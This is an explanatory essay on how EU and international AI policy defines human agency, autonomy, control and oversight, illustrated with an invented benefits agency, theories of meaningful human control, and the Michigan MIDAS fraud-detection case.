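# Human agency and control as normative concepts in AI regulation

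## What agency, autonomy, control and oversight mean

Lawmakers and public bodies use the terms "human agency" and "human control" to describe what people should keep when organisations make or prepare decisions with artificial intelligence (AI). Roughly, people should still be able to act on their own judgement, and somebody should be able to change or stop what a system does. The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into legal duties. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people a right to human intervention when certain decisions about them are made entirely by machine, and its AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

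These terms have no settled meanings. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed writing on management and on AI and found that writers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They warn that legislators who demand "human oversight" without distinguishing it from control may write the confusion into law. Ordinary usage varies too. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares communities that have formed around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. All of them invoked "human control", but people concerned with putting agents to work meant limits on what an agent may do, while people in the more socially oriented communities meant legitimacy, identity and accountability.

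### A benefits agency and its four parties

An invented example helps to distinguish the meanings. A public agency must decide 1,000 benefit claims and buys a system that recommends which to refuse. Four parties have a stake in the decisions. The claimant has applied for the benefit and will be affected by the result. The caseworker works for the agency and handles the system's recommendations. The agency chose the system, sets the rules for using it and issues the decisions in its own name. The vendor built the system and can change how it works.

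Under the AI Act, the vendor is the "provider", which develops a system and places it on the market. The agency is the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority, and the claimant is an affected person. If the agency assigns the caseworker to monitor the system and intervene where necessary, the caseworker is also the system's overseer.

A demand that "humans stay in control" could refer to any of the four parties, whose interests diverge. Suppose the agency orders its caseworkers to follow the system in all but exceptional cases. The agency gains control over its decisions, the caseworkers lose some control over theirs, and the claimant gains nothing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that a statement about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. Statements about human agency also have to specify whose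 agency they mean and at what level.

### Four words

Agency is a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and to make a difference by doing so. Philosophers and psychologists often define it by the first part alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, report the common definition as "the capacity to act intentionally". For a claimant, making a difference matters at least as much, because someone who writes a complaint that no official will open has acted intentionally but changed nothing.

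A person can have agency without control. A claimant who wins payment on appeal has changed one decision but has no power over how the system works, so it will treat other claims as before. Manheim and Homewood accordingly classify appeal to a human reviewer as a form of oversight that corrects errors after they occur, and reserve "control" for measures that prevent them.

Autonomy means different things for people and machines. An autonomous person governs their own life by their own judgement, while an autonomous machine is designed to operate without human involvement. Feng and colleagues compare two AI agents. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so in their terms it has little agency and much autonomy. The other has many tools but asks its user for feedback as it works, so it has more agency and less autonomy. (They apply "agency" to software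 in a thin sense, and acknowledge that some people deny that machines can form real intentions.) Since the developer chooses how often a system must ask for feedback, a capable system need not be autonomous. A regulator can therefore protect the autonomy of people and limit the autonomy of machines without contradiction. More autonomy for machines does not always mean less for people, since a system that paid every valid claim overnight, with no official involved, might leave claimants freer to run their own lives.

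Control is the power to determine what a system does, including the power to change it, refuse its output or stop it. The emphasis varies by field. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition based on a commander's authority over subordinate organisations and a management definition based on getting staff to carry out a strategy. In cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things, control means steering behaviour towards a goal. Chin and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which someone is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If the agency has dismissed most of its caseworkers, its director can still switch the system off at any moment, and so has control over the system. But the director can no longer get 1,000 claims decided without it, and so by this broader definition has lost control over the work the agency exists to do.

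As a legal duty, oversight means having people who monitor an AI system and can intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include both elements in their working definition and add the purpose of reducing risk. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the word more loosely, describing oversight as supervision by at least one person who "typically" has authority to influence the system, which leaves room for a supervisor who has none. An auditor at a benefits agency, for example, might have oversight without control, reading a sample of refusals each month and reporting the error rate to management with no permission to halt anything. This can be useful if somebody else acts on the report. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to be spread across several layers, with one person correcting single outputs, another watching long-run performance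 and a third enforcing legal obligations. They warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it.

Each of the four words can describe a state of affairs or express a demand about how things ought to be.

| Word | As a description | As a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The claimant can appeal, and appeals sometimes succeed. | People ought to be able to influence decisions about them. |
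| Autonomy | The claimant runs their own life; the system runs without staff. | People ought to live by their own judgement, and machines ought to run unattended only where that is acceptable. |
| Control | The vendor can change what counts as a suspicious claim, and the caseworker cannot. | The public body, and not its supplier, ought to settle that question. |
| Oversight | A caseworker looks at the recommendations. | A competent person must look at them, with the authority and time to step in. |

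Much confusion comes from mixing up the columns. The presence of a caseworker at a screen doesn't establish that an agency has met a legal standard. That depends on what the caseworker knows, is allowed to do and has time for.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, wholly or largely without human judgement. It has become common enough for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, to publish *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). There are many arrangements between full automation and an official working alone, and people use three stock phrases to classify them. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists these three as the traditional models of oversight.

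A human in the loop can intervene in each decision. This usually means that the caseworker at the benefits agency must approve each refusal before it goes out. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs. Refusals go out automatically, but the caseworker can stop or correct them. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, for instance by confining it to one type of benefit or by withdrawing it. The agency's management normally holds that power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a different third term, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The two roles overlap, but a human over the loop assumes that the system will run.

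"In the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors, and they leave hard cases open. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead distinguish the two by whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if it would not, and on the loop if it would but the person could still have prevented or changed the result. For example, one version of the agency's software might hold each refusal until the caseworker approves it, while another, almost identical on screen, sends it after two days unless the caseworker objects. If the caseworker is ill for a week, the first version sends no refusals, but the second keeps sending them.

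*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls control in the loop, where a person approves each decision, the strongest kind, but also the slowest and liable to decay into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. A caseworker with 1,000 claims to clear may approve them all without examining them. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is in the loop descriptively but provides no oversight in the normative sense. They define oversight as a role on the loop, held by someone prepared and positioned to notice problems and act on them. They allow that one person may hold both roles, though whoever runs a process finds it harder to judge it from outside. Their scheme is a proposal for how to use these terms and does not bind any court, but it explains how an office could add a human signature to every decision without protecting claimants any better.

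### From air-traffic control to AI policy

The idea of keeping a human in the loop is older than AI regulation. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, traces it to American research on aviation safety after the Second World War. Engineers could by then automate parts of flying and air-traffic control, and had to decide which tasks to give to machines and which to leave to people, a problem researchers call function allocation.

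Its founding document is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report that ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They compared people and machines ability by ability, in what later researchers named the Fitts list. They considered people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience after long intervals, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. They considered machines better at acting fast and with force, doing repetitive work, computing, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once.

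Fitts and his colleagues rightly hedged their comparison of humans and machines by saying that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. They reported that no machine could reason inductively, but machine-learning systems now do so routinely, drawing general rules from masses of examples. An argument for keeping the caseworker because humans have better judgement than machines therefore needs new evidence for each task and each generation of technology. An argument that a claimant is owed a human decision, whether or not a machine would decide more accurately, does not depend on that comparison. Fitts and his colleagues did not need this second argument, because they measured an air-traffic system by its safety and efficiency, and nobody in their report had a legal claim to be heard.

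Their report also contains a warning that is hard to reconcile with how the idea was later used. One of the four roles it considered for people in future systems was to monitor automatic equipment and take over in an emergency, much like today's human on the loop. They doubted that this would work, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and nobody can take over sensibly without having followed the situation beforehand. They suggested instead that "in general machines should monitor humans". This was partly informed opinion. They acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations, and the report's own foreword called the point open to question. Later research on how well people supervise machines, including their tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias), gave the warning stronger support.

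Keeping a human in the loop soon became a political matter as well as an engineering one, and came to express a view about who ought to be in charge. Koulu, drawing on the historian David Mindell, recounts that the Apollo space programme kept astronauts visibly at the controls partly to contrast a self-reliant American hero with a supposedly over-automated Soviet rival. The phrase "human in the loop" also entered the debate over autonomous weapons, where it led to calls for "meaningful human control". Koulu argues that when European officials began to write AI policy, they adopted the old contrast between human and machine but left out the decades of research on its limits. Koulu quotes the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who observed that lawmakers tend to respond to problems of automation by "simply inserting or removing a human from the loop".

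### Guidelines and binding law

Much of this policy first took the form of soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and recommendations that no court enforces directly. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which list human agency and oversight as a requirement, are one example. Binding law, or hard law, such as the GDPR and the AI Act, creates rights and duties that courts or regulators can enforce. The benefits agency may face criticism for ignoring a guideline, but it may face an order or a fine for breaching a regulation.

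Soft law still has effects. Koulu notes that guidelines from an institution as powerful as the EU carry its authority and supply early definitions of the problem that legislators can later turn into rules. "Human oversight" began as a heading in the 2019 guidelines and became Article 14 of the AI Act. Writing in 2020, before the Act existed, Koulu saw a danger in turning oversight from a recommendation into law. Anyone can ask whether people are able to perform oversight while it is only recommended, but once a statute defines rights and obligations in terms of it, officials and courts focus on whether an agency has complied, and the earlier question becomes much harder to raise.

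## How policy documents define human agency

AI policy documents rarely define human agency as a philosopher would. Instead, under headings that contain the word "agency", they describe what an AI system should do for people or what people should be able to do to an AI system. Readers have to infer from the wording whose agency is meant, which differs between documents and sometimes changes within a sentence.

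### The European wording

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed to advise it, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines make "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements. Users should be able to make "informed autonomous decisions regarding AI systems", which requires enough knowledge to understand and deal with a system and, where possible, a way to assess or challenge it. The guidelines also warn of manipulation, deception, and "herding and conditioning", which may influence people without their noticing.

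The experts thus wrote more about whether people act on their own reasons than about whether those actions make a difference. Only the ability to challenge a system clearly gives people influence, and the experts qualified it with "where possible".

Their use of the word "users" is a bigger problem. They described one GDPR right as key to user autonomy: the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. But the GDPR gives that right to the data subject, the person the data describe. At the benefits agency, the user is the caseworker, who logs in and reads the recommendations, while the claimant never touches the system. A promise that users will make informed decisions covers the claimant only if one stretches "user" to include people on whom somebody else uses the system.

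On the same day, the European Commission published *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication to the other EU institutions that supported the seven requirements and condensed them. The experts had wanted AI to support a "democratic, flourishing and equitable society", but the Commission dropped "democratic". It mentioned the GDPR right only in a footnote, and it made the "overall wellbeing of the user" central to a system's functionality instead of "user autonomy".

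A system can improve people's wellbeing without respecting their autonomy. For example, one that moved every claimant onto whichever benefit paid most, without asking them, might make them better off, even though some would have preferred a smaller payment with fewer conditions. The Commission apparently considered "wellbeing" and "autonomy" close enough in meaning to exchange in the summary. This should not be read as a change of policy, since the Commission also kept a warning that AI should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy".

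Five years later the requirement reappeared in recital 27 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. In recital 27, legislators summarised the experts' requirement as meaning that AI should be "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and should work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. The summary drops the word "users", which helps the claimant, but it also leaves out manipulation and herding, so it no longer indicates what agency needs protection from.

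### The international wording

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. They called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that such safeguards should also address risks from misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. The same principle lists "autonomy of individuals" among the values that organisations developing or operating AI must respect. Autonomy is therefore a value to protect for its own sake, while human agency is a safeguard against risk that these organisations must provide. The people affected by AI appear under a separate principle on transparency, which asks for information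 that lets them challenge an output that harms them.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) opens with the concern that AI influences "human thinking, interaction and decision-making". Its principle of human oversight and determination allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, as long as humans make that decision and keep ultimate responsibility. As a rule, they should not leave life and death decisions to AI systems. Member states also agreed that oversight includes both supervision by individuals and "inclusive public oversight". Much of this concerns people collectively. If a parliament votes to automate benefit decisions after a public debate, humans have determined the matter in UNESCO's sense, even if most claimants would have preferred to deal with an official.

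The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addresses autonomy and oversight in different articles of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 7 obliges states to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of AI systems. Another article covers transparency and oversight, but does not specify that the oversight must be human. The Convention therefore avoids implying that a state respects individual autonomy simply by providing for oversight. The drawback is that Article 7 is general and leaves each state to decide which measures are sufficient.

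CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but it has not yet entered into force. That requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still outstanding. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act. The Act will therefore largely determine what respect for individual autonomy requires of a company selling software to a European benefits agency.

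| Text | Whose agency or autonomy | What threatens it | What protects it | Does the text bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's guidelines, 2019 | Users of AI systems | Manipulation, deception, fully automated decisions | Knowledge, means of challenge, human oversight | No |
| European Commission, 2019 | Individuals and users | Systems that limit or misguide people | Human oversight, with more testing where oversight is weak | No |
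| AI Act, recital 27, 2024 | People in general | Not stated | Control and oversight by humans | Not by itself, but it guides interpretation |
| OECD, 2024 | Individuals for autonomy; unspecified for agency | Misuse and unintended uses | Safeguards supplied by developers and operators | No |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Individuals and the public collectively | Influence on thought; handing over decisions | Human responsibility, individual and public oversight | No |
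| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Individuals | Activities at any stage of a system's life | Measures that each state chooses | Once in force |

The non-binding texts have wider political support than the treaty, probably in part because they are not binding. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and 47 jurisdictions endorse the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) records that many states made clear during the negotiations that they regarded the UNESCO text as entirely voluntary.

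### Three roles for "human"

Much of the difficulty in these texts comes from the word "human", which can refer to the people who set AI's goals, the people whose dignity and choices AI must respect, or the people who oversee machines.

A text that calls AI a tool implies that people set its goals, because a tool has no purposes of its own. In recital 6 of the AI Act, for example, AI should be "a tool for people" that ultimately increases human well-being. For a benefits system, the goal-setters are parliament, which writes the eligibility rules, and the agency, which decides that the software should look for false claims. The bearer of dignity and choice is above all the claimant. The overseer is the caseworker. Recital 73 covers this role by requiring that a high-risk system be "responsive to the human operator" and unable to override its built-in limits.

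The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* shift within a single paragraph from a person governing their own life to a person supervising a machine at work. Their principle of respect for human autonomy first says that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". It then says that the division of tasks between people and machines should leave room for human choice, which means securing human oversight of work processes. Legal commentators have also tied agency to oversight. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* argues that humans must maintain their own agency, which is "manifested in exercising oversight", and that this makes them the final arbiters of how AI is used. That may well describe the caseworker, but it does not describe the claimant.

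The benefits agency example shows that humans can have agency in two of the three roles while the claimant, in the third, has none. Suppose parliament has set the system's purpose and the caseworker is free to reject any recommendation. The agency can truthfully report that humans set the goals and oversee the machine. But the claimant may not know that the system exists, and may be unable to correct the old address that caused it to flag the claim.

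Replacing "human" or "individual" with the name of a particular party helps show whom a policy statement fits. The Commission wanted AI to support individuals in making "more informed choices in accordance with their goals". This wording suits a person who uses AI to plan a journey or compare mortgages. It only partly fits the caseworker, who makes the choices but works towards the agency's goals. It hardly fits the claimant, because the system sorts the claim for somebody else and offers the claimant no choices to improve. The wording is therefore a poor fit for the people institutions make decisions about, who have the most to lose.

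The roles are still connected. A caseworker who notices the old address and corrects it protects the claimant's interests, sometimes better than an appeals form would. The caseworker also has dignity, and an employee who spends the day confirming a machine's output loses some of it, so the experts had some reason to mention work processes. But putting agency and oversight under one heading does not ensure that oversight serves the claimant.

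### From autonomy to risk

The 2019 texts gave oversight a purpose connected with agency. The European Commission, adopting its experts' wording, said that oversight helps ensure that a system "does not undermine human autonomy" or have other adverse effects. Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act instead aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14 mentions autonomy only in requiring oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context.

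The change was more gradual than the two sentences suggest. The Commission had already said in 2019 that having a person intervene in every decision was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Like its experts, it proposed that the less humans can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This makes sense if oversight exists to catch errors, because better testing leaves fewer to catch, but much less sense if oversight exists to protect autonomy. Testing the benefits software for another year might halve wrong refusals, but it would not give claimants any more say in the decision.

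The change is partly due to the kind of law the AI Act is. Article 1 lists the functioning of the internal market first among the Act's purposes, which also include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. In recital 66, legislators defended the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as necessary to reduce risks and no more restrictive of trade than they had to be. Anyone who has to justify a burden on trade needs to point to a hazard, and a faulty product or a discriminatory refusal is easier to point to than a loss of self-government.

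A focus on preventing harmful outcomes misses cases in which nothing goes measurably wrong. Suppose the system correctly recommends refusing a claim, and the agency refuses it without letting the claimant explain a missed appointment. The explanation would not have changed the result, so there was little for the caseworker to do if oversight exists only to prevent harmful outcomes. But if oversight is meant to protect autonomy, the agency wronged the claimant by treating the file as all that mattered when the claimant had reasons to give. The term "fundamental rights" in Article 14 may cover this loss. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no separate right to autonomy, but it protects dignity and private life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long treated personal autonomy as a principle underlying the right to private life. How much of the 2019 guidelines' purpose survives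 in Article 14 will therefore depend on how broadly courts read these rights. Article 14 also applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whereas the guidelines addressed every AI system.

The statute still has considerable advantages. It covers risks to anyone's fundamental rights, including those of the claimant, whom the word "user" left out. An inspector can also check which risks the vendor identified and what the caseworker can do about them, but would struggle to establish whether software had, on the whole, supported human self-determination. Someone whose claim the agency has wrongly refused is better served by a binding duty, even one with a narrow purpose, than by a broad guideline.

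That benefit is still to come, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. If a benefits system is in use before its deadline and nobody significantly changes its design, the vendor and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

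### Protection without an overseer

Other parts of the AI Act protect agency directly, without relying on human oversight. The first of these provisions, in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025 and include a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The concern that recital 27 left out returns in recital 29, which states that such techniques can subvert people's "autonomy, decision-making and free choices".

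The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause somebody significant harm. The distortion of behaviour may be the system's objective or only its effect. A companion rule bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It does not require a hidden or deceptive technique, but the same harm condition applies.

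Suppose the benefits agency adds a chatbot designed to discourage appeals, which falsely tells refused claimants that they could lose their other payments if they appeal. A claimant who would have appealed gives up and loses six months' rent. This plausibly meets every condition of the ban. If only €15 were at stake, the lie and the lost choice would be the same, but a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant. Even where the Act comes closest to protecting autonomy for its own sake, it also requires a harm other than the loss of autonomy.

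The 2026 amendment extended Article 5 to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Providers are liable if they intended this use, or if it was reasonably foreseeable and they lacked adequate safeguards. The European Union lists victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life" among the things at risk. This ban is an exception because it has no threshold of significant harm. It depends on whether the person agreed, so it gives people a veto over what somebody else's system may do with their likeness, even if they have never used the system or heard of it.

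The Act's disclosure duties protect a different condition of agency, which is knowing what one is dealing with. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions. The European Commission says the aim is to counter "misinformation and manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception". These duties began to apply in August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

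Knowledge helps people choose only if they have an alternative. A claimant who learns that the agency's chatbot is a machine does not thereby gain the right to speak to a caseworker. The timing is awkward as well. Another provision, Article 26, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but it belongs to the group of duties postponed until December 2027. For the moment, the AI Act entitles claimants to know that the chatbot answering their questions is artificial, but not that software has recommended refusing their claim. (The GDPR may fill part of the gap where the decision is fully automated.)

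Article 50 also contains a small example of one human role replacing another in binding law. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must normally disclose its origin. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Readers then get an editor's supervision instead of information that would have helped them judge the text for themselves. That may be a fair exchange if a newspaper has competent editors, but it is a poor one if the review is only a glance before publication.

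AI companies now use the same vocabulary. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, including human agency. The foundation, however, is a different value, faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. Users therefore choose the goals, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. If a caseworker asked such a model to draft a letter refusing a claim, it would follow the caseworker's intent, and the claimant would depend on the other values or on the law for protection.

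## What it means to control an AI system

Policy documents call for human control of AI without settling what that control requires. At the benefits agency, a person might count as in control because they can stop the system, because it responds to the reasons they care about, or because they must approve every refusal before it goes out. A person can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

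### The power to override or stop

On the simplest account, which one might call operational, a person controls a system if they can change its output or switch it off. Several parties can have operational control over different things. A caseworker may be able to reject a recommendation, a director to suspend the software, and the vendor to alter it for every agency that uses it.

The main attraction of this account is that people can test whether someone has control in this sense. An inspector can ask the caseworker to reject a recommendation and check whether the refusal letter still goes out. But the power to intervene is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. The operator affects what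 happens next but has too little information to do so sensibly.

They also note that people can influence one part of a process but not another part that matters more. The caseworker may be free to reverse any refusal but have no say in which claimants the system selects for investigation. If most of the unfairness lies in that selection, reversing refusals leaves most of it in place.

### Meaningful human control

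Campaigners who called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, such as the group Article 36, argued that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that this principle had won wide support although policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and tried to supply one that would also apply to civilian systems.

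The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors, although they see good reason to go out and help a person in the street, fails the first condition. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory. They treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the combination of people and machine.

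They call the first requirement tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be disposed to behave differently if the reasons or facts were different, so a record of good results is not enough. They illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

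A benefits system could have the same defect. Suppose that many of the fraudsters in its training data had recently moved house, and the software learned to flag anyone with a new address. Its results would look good as long as most applicants who had recently moved were making false claims. But the agency's reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant is not entitled to the money, and the software would also flag an honest claimant who had just moved. The software therefore fails to track the agency's reason even before it makes its first mistake. The agency as a whole could still meet the requirement if its caseworkers reliably caught such cases, because the requirement applies to people and machines together.

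The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

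It matters that one person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits agency could be in the same position. The vendor's engineers know that the software misjudges people who have moved, but they regard refusals as the agency's business. The director accepts responsibility for refusals but believes the sales brochure. No one person both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the system is outside meaningful human control. The result is a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is properly responsible for the outcome. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human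 control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to identify somebody who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not only somebody to blame afterwards.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that meaningful control always requires a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They doubt, however, that existing military procedures would be enough to replace that requirement. By their standard, the agency could automate refusals and keep meaningful control if the software reliably applied the legal test of entitlement and a responsible manager understood the software. (Whether the GDPR would allow this is a separate question.) The agency could also gain control by giving the software easier work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists,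 and the agency could likewise send every claimant with a new address straight to a caseworker.

The greatest difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons. Parliament may want the benefit to reach everyone entitled to it, the agency may want to cut spending, the caseworker may want to clear the queue, and the claimant wants a chance to explain. A system could track any one of these reasons and ignore the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not specify whose reasons to choose, and they acknowledge that the choice is a moral and political one.

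### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux distinguish people in the loop from people on the loop only by whether a decision would result if the person did nothing, setting aside responsibility. They call the role in the loop "constitutive" and compare it to a gate, and the role on the loop "corrective" and compare it to a switch.

Engineers have long ranked automation on scales of increasing machine authority, which can make this difference look small. At level five of one influential scale, the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it acts unless a human vetoes the action in time. Baum and Laux point out that moving from level five to level six replaces a gate with a switch.

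They also divide corrective involvement by when it can take effect. Synchronous involvement can change a decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker at the agency has two days to object to each refusal. Asynchronous involvement can change only later decisions, as when an auditor reads last month's refusals and has the software adjusted. Anticipatory involvement sets limits in advance and revises them with experience, as when a manager forbids the software to refuse claims from people with new addresses and reviews that rule every quarter. All three may improve the system, but once the software has recommended a refusal, only the caseworker can stop it from taking effect.

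A person who watches and decides not to intervene is harder to classify. If a caseworker reads a correct refusal and lets it go out, the result is the same as if no one had read it. Baum and Laux nevertheless consider such watching a large part of good oversight, because the caseworker would have stopped an incorrect refusal. An agency therefore cannot measure oversight just by counting interventions, since a caseworker who never objects may have a good system or may have stopped reading.

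How the taxonomy classifies a human's role depends on how one describes the process, and this weakness matters for regulation. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The benefits agency might likewise require a caseworker's approval for every refusal while the software opens fraud investigations by itself. The agency could then truthfully announce that a human decides every refusal, and leave out the investigations. A regulator who uses the taxonomy therefore has to list the decisions that affect claimants before asking who controls each one.

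Baum and Laux separately distinguish "complementary" arrangements, in which people could reach their judgement without the machine, from "hybrid" ones, in which they could not because they partly think through the machine's representations. One of their examples is a hospital doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor has adopted its way of assessing risk. Similarly, a caseworker who has spent years looking at flagged claims may come to find a new address suspicious. The caseworker still has full power to reject the software's recommendations, but will tend to share its mistakes. Testing the override button or mapping who approves what would not reveal this problem.

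### Nine purposes for a person in the loop

These accounts describe a person's power or position, but a lawmaker also has to decide what the person is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that unless this is decided, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked. They list nine roles as illustrations, not as a complete set. The right-hand column gives an example of each from the benefits agency.

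| Role | Purpose | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for individual circumstances and counter bias | The caseworker notices that an address is out of date. |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Staff decide claims by hand when the software fails. |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | The caseworker explains a refusal. |
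| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the people affected | The claimant deals with an official who listens. |
| Accountability | To make somebody answerable | A named official signs each refusal. |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | The agency assures parliament that humans review its decisions. |
| Friction | To slow the process down | The need for approval limits the number of refusals per day. |
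| "Warm body" | To preserve human jobs | The agency keeps its caseworkers employed. |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | A clerk enters the claimant's answers and explains the result. |

Crootof and colleagues use "warm body" for the aim of protecting jobs, and "stand-in" for a human whose presence is merely symbolic. They suspect that many humans in the loop are now stand-ins, but they offer no count.

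People usually think of human involvement as a way to correct a system's errors. Crootof and colleagues give an example similar to the invented agency. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not check, and charged them with fraud. If they did not respond, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings in cases a human had reviewed.

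The gap suggests that the reviewers helped considerably, but it does not measure exactly how much, because the audit was not an experiment and the cases that humans reviewed may have differed from the others. Even in the cases that humans reviewed, the agency wrongly accused 44 out of every 100 people it charged with fraud. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. If the new reviewers did no better than the old ones, Michigan would have met that commitment and still have accused many innocent people.

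A caseworker can serve one purpose without serving another. Suppose a caseworker phones each refused claimant, listens patiently and explains the decision, but has no authority to change it. This caseworker is a good interface and may help the decision seem legitimate, but cannot correct mistakes. Suppose a second caseworker fixes hundreds of mistaken recommendations but never speaks to a claimant, so those whose refusals stand receive no explanation.

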